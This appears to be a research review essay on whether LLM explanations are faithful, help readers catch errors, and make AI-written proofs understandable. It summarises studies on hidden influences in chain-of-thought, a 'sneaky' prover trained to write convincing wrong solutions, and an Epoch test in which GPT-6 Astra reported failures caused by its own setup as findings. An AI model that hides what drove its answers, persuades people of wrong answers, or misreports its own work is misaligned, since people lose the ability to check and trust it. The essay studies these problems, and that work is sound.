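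Even poor explanations can save work. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) studied models that decide whether two records, such as two camera listings, describe the same thing. Across three models and ten datasets, the models' explanations were often unstable and only weakly related to what drove the decision. Established methods that analyse a model from outside were much more trustworthy but required too much computation to be practical. Starting such an analysis from the model's own explanation gave similar quality with as little as a tenth of the computation.

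### Larger models and further training

Studies disagree about whether larger models are more faithful:

| Study | Test | Models | Result for larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siegel and colleagues | Mentioning inserted words | 75, up to 72 billion parameters | More faithful |
| Kalyvas and colleagues | Edits that change the verdict | 10, from 1 to 72 billion | More faithful |
| Xin | Following an altered step | 25, up to 14 billion | More dependent on the text |
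| *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* | Predicting answers to changed questions | 18, open and closed | Better in two open families, no clear trend in closed models |
| Young | Mentioning hints | 12, from 7 to 685 billion | Size matters less than training and model family |
| Hase and Potts | Mentioning hints | 3, from 4 to 235 billion | No clear difference |
| *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* | Cutting the text short | Claude models | Often less dependent on the text |
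| Matton and colleagues | Changing facts in the question | 3, from two companies | Less faithful |

The falling trends are the easiest to explain, because a larger model can solve more problems without writing anything down, so cutting its text short will change fewer answers. Xin's swaps are too hard for any of the tested models to do without writing, and dependence on the written text rises with size on that task. Both results can be right, and neither shows whether explanations report the real influences on an answer. Matton and colleagues' comparison involves only three models, which differ in much more than size.

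The range of sizes probably explains much of the rest. Very small models are bad at explaining because they are bad at most tasks. In Xin's study, models that tracked the boxes more accurately also followed altered steps more often (correlation 0.99). Most of the gains Kalyvas and colleagues found came below 8 billion parameters, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also suggests that size matters little beyond a modest level of ability. But this can't be the full explanation, because Siegel and colleagues found improvement within model families up to 72 billion parameters, and Llama 3 gained another 25 points on sentence pairs between 8 and 70 billion.

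Among larger models, training seems to matter more than size. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) compared two models that each use 10 billion parameters per token. MiniMax's model scored 37% on a measure of whether it needed its written steps, and Qwen's scored 0%. Outcome rewards alone seem to help only up to a point. When Anthropic trained an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard maths and coding problems, the model mentioned hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

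Training aimed at faithfulness does better. Hase and Potts reward a chain of thought if another model can determine from it whether a hint changed the answer. Their score combines the share of answer-changing hints that this second model identifies with the share of other hints that it correctly rules out. Before training, Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters both scored 35%. Training improved the larger model more, raising its score to 70% and the smaller model's to 61% on kinds of hint that had not appeared in training.

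The improvement didn't extend to hints against an option, such as a comment in the question marking one choice as incorrect. Even when Hase and Potts trained the large model on such hints, its score rose only from 53% to 57%.

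## Verifiability: whether an explanation helps readers catch errors

A faithful explanation shows how the model reached its answer, but most readers want to know whether the answer is right. An explanation that makes every answer more convincing leaves them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Balanced verifiability

*Justified or Just Convincing?* turns verifiability into a score. Raters first see a question and an answer without any explanation, and judge whether the answer is right. Their verdicts sort the answers into four groups:

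| | Rater was right without the explanation | Rater was wrong without the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Easy-to-spot error | Hard-to-spot error |
| Right answer | Easy to confirm | Hard to confirm |

Raters then judge the answers with the explanation. Balanced verifiability is the average of their accuracy in the four groups:

(hard-to-spot errors + easy-to-spot errors + hard to confirm + easy to confirm) / 4

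A rater who accepts every answer catches no errors and confirms every right answer, and so scores

(0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5

This is true however often the model is right. Suppose a model gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and five of the wrong ones are hard to spot. A rater who accepts every answer has an ordinary accuracy of 90%. A more careful rater catches two of the five hard-to-spot errors and four of the five easy ones. This rater also accepts 7 of the 10 right answers that are hard to confirm and 74 of the 80 that are easy to confirm. The careful rater's ordinary accuracy is only 87%, but the balanced score is (0.4 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.925)/4, or about 0.71.

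A rater who ignores the explanation and repeats every earlier verdict also scores 0.5, since (0 + 1 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.5. But a score above 0.5 doesn't prove that the explanation helped. A rater who ignored it, solved each problem again and was right 80% of the time would score about 0.8, if the new mistakes were independent of the old ones. So the score is better for comparing explanations than for deciding whether a particular one is good.

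### Nineteen students and three language models

The paper's main results rely on ratings from three language models, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. To test whether these models judge like people, the researchers recruited 19 undergraduates who had passed a test of maths and English. Each student judged 16 answers to competition problems, eight with an explanation and eight without. They had up to four minutes per answer and could not use paper or calculators.

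The students were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them. The difference is about four judgments out of 152, so it doesn't show that explanations hurt, but there is no sign that they helped.

The models seemed to benefit much more. When they had to reply at once, their accuracy rose from 55.0% without explanations to 84.8% with them. This increase is misleading, because the researchers had chosen the answers so that about half had fooled models in that situation. When the models could think briefly first, they were right 85.0% of the time without any explanation.

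In the main experiments, the raters think before judging an answer without an explanation, but not before judging one with an explanation. The researchers chose this combination because it agreed best with the students, but the agreement was only about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They call this agreement high, which somewhat overstates it.

### Readers who can't work out the answer

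The students may have gained little because they could solve many of the problems themselves. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) looked for readers who couldn't solve the problems. They showed high-school graduates DeepSeek-R1's answers to science and maths problems from a very hard engineering entrance exam. The 125 participants, in five groups of 25, each judged four right and four wrong answers, earning $0.25 for each correct judgment.

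| What readers saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was 47.3% when readers saw only the answer and between 40.9% and 43.9% with each kind of explanation. Compared with the answer alone, the full chain of thought made readers accept many more right answers and almost exactly as many wrong ones. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that chains of thought and one-sided arguments increase false trust.

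Showing readers arguments for and against an answer reduced their acceptance of wrong answers the most, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. If the arguments made no difference, a gap of 7 points or more would still appear about 30% of the time, assuming the judgments were independent. The idea is sensible, since a reader who can't find the flaw in an argument may recognise it when someone else points it out, but it needs a larger test.

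Readers who found a chain of thought helpful were worse at judging the answers. They accepted 87% of the answers and were correct in 56% of their judgments, while readers who found it unhelpful accepted 36% and were correct in 67%. An unconvincing explanation can therefore be useful, because readers sometimes have good reason to reject it.

Explanations seemed to help only people who didn't already know the answer. When readers saw the chain of thought, the share of correct judgments rose from 46.7% to 58.9% among those who said they couldn't solve the problem, and from 47.4% to 61.7% among those who thought they might solve it with more time. It fell from 80.0% to 63.6% among those who said they already knew the answer. These subgroups are small, but the pattern makes sense, because someone who knows the answer has little to gain from reading an argument and may be persuaded to change a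 correct answer.

An MIT Media Lab study similarly found that deliberately deceptive explanations could strengthen people's belief in misinformation. Some people who were confident in their own knowledge were more influenced by the misleading reasoning.

### More confidence, same accuracy

People generally overestimate how accurate language models are. Research led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers distinguishes two problems (UC Irvine, 2025). The calibration gap is the difference between the model's confidence in an answer and readers' confidence in it. If a model assigns its answer a 60% chance of being right and readers put it at 90%, the gap is 30 points. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones and how well the model's confidence distinguishes them.

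In the same research, longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Rewriting the explanations to reflect the model's confidence narrowed both gaps, so readers do respond to expressions of doubt.

*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. In the study, 27 people worked on visual puzzles, each a three-by-three grid of shapes with one missing. They chose an answer on their own, then saw the AI's answer, and then its explanation, which was either text or a heatmap of the parts of the picture that influenced the AI's answer. They could change their own answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing the explanation.

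| | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made people more accurate but no more confident. The explanation raised their confidence slightly and did not improve their accuracy, though the experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a modest benefit from the explanations.

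An explanation's style can also raise readers' confidence. A Penn State news article, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), reports that people became less wary of a chatbot the more conversational it was, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". *Explaining Too Much?* (2026) found that the link between seeing a model's reasoning and overestimation was statistically explained by how much people enjoyed it, not how much they trusted it. This fits the idea that people mistake ease of reading for quality, though a statistical link can't prove it. The paper suggests asking people for their own reasoning before they see the model's.

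### Explanations against a bare probability

If explanations mostly add confidence, a plain number might help readers more. Cohen and colleagues tested this with another 100 people, 20 in each of five groups. Each person solved ten visual puzzles, and the AI's answer was wrong on four of them. In this experiment, catching an error meant rejecting the AI's answer and finding the right one.

People who saw a written explanation caught 13 of 80 AI errors (16.2%), while people who saw the probabilities the AI gave to each option caught 30 of 80 (37.5%). This looks like a strong case against explanations.

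This evidence is weaker than it looks. Cohen and colleagues later revised the paper and retitled it *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. In the revision, the difference in caught errors across the kinds of support is not statistically significant (*p* = .055). The first version reported *p* < .001, but that test apparently also included people working without AI and a simulated mixture of human and AI answers. The written explanations and the probabilities also came from different AI models, so the two groups may have faced different mistakes.

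In both versions of the paper, explanations also did better than probabilities on a different task.

### When readers can check

Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was again right on six questions out of ten.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Accuracy | AI errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 27.5% |
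| Explanation by a language model | 72.5% | 47.5% |
| Explanation by an LSAT expert | 55.5% | 36.2% |
| Probabilities | 47.0% | 35.0% |

People who saw the model's explanation did much better than the model alone, which scored 60%. They followed the model more often when it was right and caught more of its errors. The accuracy result is convincing, but the result for caught errors is less certain because Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for both, and one is probably a copying mistake.

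The tasks probably produced different results because explanations of LSAT questions are easier to check. An LSAT question is a short text, so if an explanation claims that the passage rules something out, the reader can look at the passage. To check an explanation of a visual puzzle, the reader has to turn sentences about shapes and positions back into a picture. Cohen and colleagues suggest this reason too, but caution that the tasks also differed in the AI model, the quality of the explanations and the probabilities. On the LSAT questions, the model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so these probabilities were of little use as a warning.

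Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. But people relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources, or when its explanation was visibly inconsistent. Readers can compare an answer with a source, and they can infer from a contradiction that at least one statement is false, even if they know nothing about the subject.

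People can be very good at finding an error that appears in a written solution. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) planted single errors in GPT-5's solutions to school maths, logic and factual questions. Each error was either a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the question or an earlier step. Fifty people judged solutions with and without errors, presented in six formats.

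| Format | Preferred it overall | Found the planted error | Saw an error in a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Ordered subproblems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| Most common of several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

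People's preferences weren't that far from what helped them most, although Lim and colleagues stress the difference. The most popular format, which separates the plan from the solution, was not the most helpful, but it led plain step-by-step reasoning by only 13 people to 11. Plain reasoning was also the format people most often picked as the best for detecting errors.

The false-alarm rates deserve even less weight. Each person judged one solution per format, so 7.7% and 20.8% could be 2 out of 26 and 5 out of 24. The formats differ more in how often readers found errors. Readers of the plan format may have missed so many because a plan can look sensible even when the solution below it contains a mistake.

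These solutions had about four steps on average, and the readers knew to look for errors. Real errors are often harder to find than planted ones, and a chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens. The experiments on people therefore support a fairly narrow claim, that explanations help when the reader can check them, the error shows in the text, and checking takes little enough work that the reader will do it.

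### Rewording and outside information

Polishing the style of an explanation can make it less verifiable. *Justified or Just Convincing?* tested three rewrites of small models' explanations: numbered steps, a formal professional style, and a shorter version without repetition. On school maths problems, all three lowered balanced verifiability for every model tested, by up to 0.08. The effects on competition maths were small and mixed.

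Rewording can't tell a reader which step is wrong if the writer doesn't know, and it can remove clues. The shorter version reduced error detection most on school maths, where raters caught 10 to 19 percentage points fewer of the hard-to-spot errors. They may have used some of the repetition to check the sums.

The researchers ranked explanations by the model's confidence and rewrote the least confident ones in uncertain language, but this didn't help much either. In most cases, the best policy was to rewrite all the explanations or none, and the gain was usually below 0.02. These models' confidence didn't separate their right answers from their wrong ones. Steyvers's more encouraging result depends on the model's confidence helping to predict whether its answers are right.

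Two other methods did help, because they added information. In reflect-and-rephrase, a model compares an explanation with several other attempts at the same question and notes where they disagree. It then rewrites the explanation with the doubtful steps marked. This raised balanced verifiability by 0.02 to 0.08 in all six combinations of three models and two maths tests. For Tulu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model, raters caught 61% of hard-to-spot errors in school maths, up from 42%.

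The method didn't reliably help with factual questions. If a model wrongly believes that a treaty dates from 1848, five more attempts may all give 1848, and their agreement makes the error look correct. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, the method lowered Tulu's score by 0.07.

For factual questions, the researchers used a method called oracle-rephrase. One model lists the claims in the explanation, a stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) judges each claim, and the first model rewrites the explanation with visible notes on false or unverifiable claims. The method raised the score for all three models on both factual tests, by 0.03 to 0.09. Raters caught 51% of Llama 3.1's hard-to-spot errors on general exam questions, up from 29%.

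Readers predictably make better judgments when a stronger model has marked the mistakes for them. They are then trusting the stronger model, and they could have asked it the original question instead. The result is still useful when the checker is a search engine or a database that can verify single claims but can't answer the question.

### Larger and further-trained models

*Justified or Just Convincing?* followed two small models through their training. These are the results for Tulu 3.1 on school maths:

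| Stage | Accuracy | Balanced verifiability | Hard-to-spot errors caught | Easy-to-spot errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 32.4% | 0.737 | 0.703 | 0.897 |
| Training on example answers | 65.9% | 0.854 | 0.717 | 0.872 |
| Preference training | 82.2% | 0.823 | 0.602 | 0.824 |
| Final release | 88.2% | 0.839 | 0.656 | 0.830 |

The paper concludes that training greatly improves accuracy but leaves verifiability flat. In its detailed figures, however, balanced verifiability rose by 0.05 to 0.13 from the pre-trained model to the final one in all eight combinations of two models and four tests. With the final models, raters were reliably better only at confirming right answers. They caught fewer of the easy-to-spot errors in all eight cases and more of the hard-to-spot ones in six.

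Preference training, which rewards text that raters like, seems to be the main cause of the problem. After this training, raters caught a smaller share of errors in 14 of 16 comparisons. The paper's explanation is that the training makes wrong answers as polished as right ones, which removes the cues that raters used. That is plausible, but the model also got more questions right after the training, so the remaining errors may have been on harder questions. Sorting the errors by how easily raters spot them without an explanation only partly corrects for this.

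The comparison between models points the same way. These are the results on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects:

| Model | Accuracy | Balanced verifiability | Hard-to-spot errors caught | Easy-to-spot errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 56.3% | 0.654 | 0.479 | 0.844 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.4% | 0.629 | 0.329 | 0.657 |
| Tulu 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 0.648 | 0.320 | 0.835 |
| Qwen3 8B | 71.2% | 0.639 | 0.426 | 0.568 |
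| Grok 4 | 71.6% | 0.539 | 0.073 | 0.198 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.1% | 0.590 | 0.166 | 0.353 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.3% | 0.563 | 0.052 | 0.275 |

Raters who had correctly rejected a wrong answer from DeepSeek-V3 when they saw no explanation accepted it about 72% of the time after reading the model's explanation. Some of this may come from the set-up, because the raters could think before judging the bare answer but had to judge the explained one immediately. They were also small models reading the work of a much larger one. A person reading about an unfamiliar subject is in much the same position, but the study didn't test people on these questions.

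On the maths tests, the figures for the most accurate models are unreliable because they are based on very few errors. A model that answers 98% of 200 questions correctly makes only about four errors for the raters to catch.

A more accurate model's errors aren't always harder to catch. On competition maths, Llama 4 Maverick was right 90.3% of the time and had the highest balanced verifiability of the seven models (0.833). Raters caught 78% of its hard-to-spot errors, compared with 62% for the much less accurate Llama 3.1. All seven models are well behind today's leaders, whose errors are rarer and may be easier or harder to catch.

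## Intelligibility: correct reasoning that people struggle to follow

A reader can be certain that a result is true and still not know why. The first odd numbers, for instance, always add up to a perfect square: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. The usual proof is short. The pattern starts correctly, since 1 = 1<sup>2</sup>. If the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*<sup>2</sup>, the next odd number is 2*n* + 1, and

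*n*<sup>2</sup> + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)<sup>2</sup>

so the pattern never stops. This is valid, but many people who accept it couldn't explain what odd numbers have to do with squares. A picture makes it clear:

```
1 2 3 4
2 2 3 4
3 3 3 4
4 4 4 4
```

The square contains one 1, three 2s, five 3s and seven 4s. Each new layer runs along two sides of the old square, so it has two more entries than the layer before. Someone fluent in algebra may see the same layers in the equation, but other readers learn from it only that the result is true.

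A computer can check that a proof is correct without any help from a reader. In Lean, the formal language that MathArena uses for its proof tests, a program accepts a proof if every step follows the rules. It would accept the short proof above, and also a version fifty times as long with confusing names throughout. Its verdict doesn't show which step contains the idea and which ones are routine.

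Even then, people have to check that the formal theorem means what they think it means. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as rigorous mathematics. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reviewed the Lean version in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. They report that the theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang-Mills theory. They had to write stronger tests, which the proof passed.

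### Seven pages and two pages

In 2015, a theoretical computer scientist posed two open problems at the Simons Institute. He had already worked on them, and he kept offering them to others, but nobody sent him a solution. His 2026 blog post *Even more on AI and math* describes how he finally got one.

His own attempts with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had made only partial progress. Then a colleague, Ryan O'Donnell, gave the model one of the problems and suggested that it first try to prove NP-hardness. (A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give fast methods for a large class of other problems, which most computer scientists think is impossible.) The model ran for nearly an hour and produced a proof on its first attempt.

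The proof was more than seven pages long. Both men had the AI search it for faults, partly by checking many examples, and it found none. The researcher thought the proof was probably correct, but he couldn't get a grip on it, even though the problem was his own and in his own field. On the surface, he found it well written. His difficulties were these:

- It introduced a lot of notation, and he couldn't keep it all in his head at once.
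- It gave little intuition for why the argument worked.
- It powered through complications where most mathematicians would have stopped to look for something simpler.

He decided it would be easier to prove the result himself. His proof takes two pages and establishes something slightly stronger.

The comparison is a bit unfair to ChatGPT, as he mostly acknowledges. People find their own proofs easier to remember than other people's, and his was similar in style to proofs he had written before. He also knew the answer by then and may have picked up some intuition from the long proof. Still, the two-page proof shows that the problem didn't require seven pages of heavy notation. Testing whether it is also clearer to others would require giving both proofs to experts who had written neither.

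It is also unclear whether the model could have found the simpler approach, because the post describes asking it for errors but not for a shorter proof. However, when the two men asked ChatGPT to criticise the new proof, its comments led to improvements, and the researcher was impressed by its apparent depth of understanding.

### The main idea in Section 4

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems on which, by its account, the main result had seen no progress for at least a decade. One was about games in which two players who can't communicate answer a referee's questions. The problem was to determine how fast the players' chance of winning all *n* copies of a game, played at once, shrinks as *n* grows. This is much harder when the players share entangled quantum particles. For that case, the computer scientist Henry Yuen proved in 2016 that the chance shrinks at least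 polynomially, roughly like 1/*n*. The new proof shows that it shrinks exponentially, like 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>.

In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) was in awe of the result but disappointed by the write-up. The write-up explained the routine set-up at length, then introduced what he considers the crux, a particular way of aligning quantum states, in Section 4 "without any fuss or fanfare". He thought he might be able to check all the calculations in an afternoon, but he still wouldn't know why anybody would have tried this approach or what else it could prove. He spent about an hour putting such questions to ChatGPT and was frustrated by its mixture of jargon from several fields. There was also a Lean proof, but he wrote that it gave him no understanding.

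*1st August 2026* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI also released a document in which a model reconstructs, from unpublished reasoning, how each proof came together. Yuen found it interesting but opaque, because the decisive step still appeared as a leap of intuition.

Yuen wrote these first impressions within days of the release and expected to understand the proof better with time. He also thought a couple more prompts might have cleaned up the write-up, in which case the proof is hard to follow partly because nobody asked for a better one.

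Yuen says that a human-written paper like this would have made him suspect that its authors had something to hide. Readers have long treated bad exposition as a warning. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, the mathematician Terence Tao similarly says that a terrible mathematician would also be a terrible writer and emphasise the wrong things, but that "AI has broken that signal". Tao was worried about false proofs that read well, whereas the proof in Yuen's case was correct but emphasised the wrong things.

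### Proofs that experts have understood

None of this means that proofs by AI are beyond human understanding. Experts have already mastered some of the most important ones.

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. Computer scientists had long assumed that the time this takes grows essentially like *n*<sup>2</sup>. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, published by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams in October 2026, lowers the exponent to 1.9992. An internal Anthropic model found the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it, as she explains in a note on the write-up. The sequence was the same as with the seven-page proof, except that here the experts worked from the model's argument instead of starting again.

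The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture concerns how much faster quantum computers can be on most random inputs. A startup's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, proved it in early November 2026. The proof has a Lean certificate, and Scott Aaronson reported that month in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts had read and understood the proof.

Famous problems attract this kind of effort, but other results may not. In *Blog posts from 2026*, the set theorist Asaf Karagila (2026) describes the reaction to a large batch of proofs that OpenAI released in October. He reports that about a month later, most of the people he had talked to were in no particular rush to read the papers, and some were debating whether anyone needed to decipher them at all. His contacts aren't a representative sample, and he is openly angry with OpenAI. But if there are enough proofs, most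 will have few readers even if everybody is enthusiastic.

OpenAI seems to recognise that it needs people to explain its results. It appointed teams of outside experts for three of its October discoveries, including the one on Yang-Mills theory. Their tasks include writing explanations that people can follow, according to *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), from the Chinese outlet DoNews.

### What mathematicians want from a proof

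The mathematician Bill Thurston wrote that "the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Building on this, Bessis argues in *The fall of the theorem economy* that mathematicians have always rewarded theorems, and that this worked because proving a hard theorem usually required a new concept. For example, he became known for settling a conjecture about reflection groups, but he is prouder of two definitions in a paper he never submitted to a journal. One of those definitions made the proof possible.

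He thinks AI breaks this connection because it can supply the theorem without a concept that anyone can use. He quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt on AI solutions to First Proof, a set of ten research questions from February 2026. Litt found many of the correct solutions very poorly written, and their main ideas were often completely unclear. According to Litt, the models "usually just plow ahead", while human authors tend to develop useful new objects and terminology as they go.

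Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who promotes formal proof, is more relaxed. He told Live Science that in some papers with 20 authors, each author understands one part and nobody understands the whole. He also recalled that people were very upset in the 1970s when a computer helped prove the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any map. He said the proof is now in textbooks.

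These precedents are weaker than they seem. In the 20-author paper, at least one person understands each part. For the four-colour theorem, mathematicians worked out how to reduce all maps to a long list of cases, and a computer checked the cases. A proof that a model writes and another program checks may contain no part that anybody understands.

In November 2025, users of an online forum for Lean debated a proposal from a slide by the mathematician Emily Riehl that AI-written mathematics should need both formal verification and an account in ordinary language (Lean Zulip's *Discussion*, 2025). She deliberately set a higher standard than the one people must meet. Tao supported the idea behind it. He argued that when people look for a proof, they try strategies, compare them with earlier work and learn from failures. Some of what they learn ends up in the written proof, for example in the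 notation or the order of the argument. A machine's proof, he said, can pass every test and still lack this "penumbra of additional insight and understanding".

Timothy Chow, another mathematician, raised two practical objections. Many proofs are partly human and partly automated, so it isn't clear which ones the rule would cover. And if admitting to the use of a language model means months of work in Lean, people will lie about it. The second objection is weaker now that models can write much of the Lean code themselves. But Lean code doesn't provide the readable account, which is the half of Riehl's proposal that would have helped Yuen.

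Eric Vergo argued in the same thread that machines could eventually preserve insight better than people do, because a model's failed attempts and changes of strategy are all text that can be stored, while "chalkboards get erased". Tao agreed that such records had been valuable in his own work with an AI system, and in some ways more interesting than the final results. Chow replied that recording every blind alley can make an argument harder to follow. Someone still has to decide which parts of the record matter to a reader. OpenAI's reconstruction of the quantum proof was a step toward what Vergo wanted, but it didn't help much, at least for Yuen.

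Borretti predicts in *Mathematics Without Mathematicians* that models will soon explain mathematics better than people do. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, the mathematician Baker (2026) calls AI "an amazing writing tool" and already uses it to prepare teaching notes and summarise recent developments. But those tasks mostly involve mathematics that people have already explained. A model has no earlier explanation of a new proof to draw on, which may be why experts' experiences differ so much.

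Better explanations also wouldn't remove every worry. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the mathematician Akshay Venkatesh is concerned that his colleagues will lose direct experience of understanding. The researcher with the two-page proof has a similar fear. He doubts he could have found it without years of proving related results, and wonders whether he would have put in those years if he could have pressed a button and waited an hour.

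### A video with every paper

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires each submission to its 2027 edition to include a video in which an author explains the work. The programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may both use AI, but nobody may submit more than five papers, and the submissions are public and carry the authors' names. In November the public list had 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 at the two previous editions.

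The video mainly tests whether the author understands the paper, and a paper can be unreadable even if its author does. The test isn't very strict, because an author can read out a script that a model wrote. But the video gives reviewers a second chance to find the main idea, and having to present the argument aloud gives the author a good reason to work out what that idea is. A live interview would be harder to fake, but hardly practical for 1,665 papers.

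### Tests of writing for readers

Most tests of mathematical ability ignore exposition. MathArena's developers list conveying ideas accurately among the skills it doesn't yet measure. In their one small attempt to measure it, Dekoninck and colleagues asked four AI agents to choose a topic and write a post for the MathArena blog. Each agent had 48 hours and $500 for computation, and three of the researchers reviewed every post.

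| Agent | Verdict on its post |
|---|---|
| Opus (Anthropic) | Very relevant, with new insights, but needed some editing |
| Sol (OpenAI) | Technically strong, but long and inaccessible to a general audience |
| Astra (OpenAI) | Technically strong, but long and inaccessible to a general audience |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | A moderately interesting observation, extremely poorly written |

Sol and Astra each wrote about a single problem in great technical detail. As in Yuen's complaint, their posts contained plenty of correct mathematics and too little help for the reader. But this was only one post per agent, and another attempt by the same agent might have come out quite differently. The judges were also the people who run the blog.

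Epoch AI's tests cover a wider range of work, but not much more writing. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes how the research group gave six models one attempt at each of 11 tasks from its own work, including short research reports. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee.

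Some of the failures came from misjudging what mattered. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to follow when designing a graphic, but still crammed in too much information, while a human designer produced a clean, simple chart.

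In November, Epoch tested six models again, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task. In the research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. That preference makes the first problem harder to fix, because a model is less likely to rewrite a draft it prefers. These are one organisation's judgments about a handful of its own tasks, most of which weren't mainly about writing.

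### Training for legibility

Developers can reward a model for being easy to follow, though it is difficult to measure. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Yining Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried one approach in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They trained two models on school maths problems, a large one that writes solutions (the prover) and a much smaller one that judges them (the verifier). The training alternates between them:

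1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover learns to convince the verifier. In its "helpful" role it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and in its "sneaky" role for convincing solutions that are wrong.
3. The verifier trains again with the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, and the cycle repeats.

As the verifier gets harder to fool, the helpful prover has to write solutions that even a weak judge can recognise as correct. When people judged solutions under time pressure, they became more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions as the models trained, and less accurate on the sneaky prover's. When the researchers trained a model only to reach right answers, its solutions became harder for people to judge. However, the game improved the model's accuracy only about half as much as training on answers alone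 did.

Later work has used similar rewards for other purposes, such as training for faithfulness (Hase and Potts). DeepSeek also made reasoning easier to read by rewarding the use of a single language.

The OpenAI experiment measured whether people could judge a solution, which is closer to verifiability than to intelligibility. Its readers already knew school maths, so it couldn't test whether they learned anything. A reward for intelligibility would have to depend on what readers can do afterwards. A child who has read a solution to the problem about Jeff's trucks could try the same problem with 87 vehicles. An expert who has read a new proof could try to prove a related result, though this might take days.

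Using a model as the reader would be much cheaper, but it might reward reasoning that people struggle to follow. ChatGPT found no fault in the seven-page proof. A model can look back at every definition in the text as often as it needs to, so it may have no trouble with an amount of notation that was too much for a specialist.

### Better mathematics without better exposition

There is little direct evidence on how intelligibility changes as models grow, but more capable models clearly aren't always more intelligible. Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that GPT-6.1 Sol would score 80.6% across MathArena's current tests and Claude Opus 5.5 would score 75.3%, yet Opus wrote the better post. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but in Hong's November test of real work, Astra met 65% of the requirements and Fable met 82%.

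Since models of similar ability differ this much, the gap probably depends more on how developers train them than on their size. It may also close quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65% in October, so if the two rounds are comparable, its successor gained 17 points in a month. Epoch has already dropped one task from the test, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first try.
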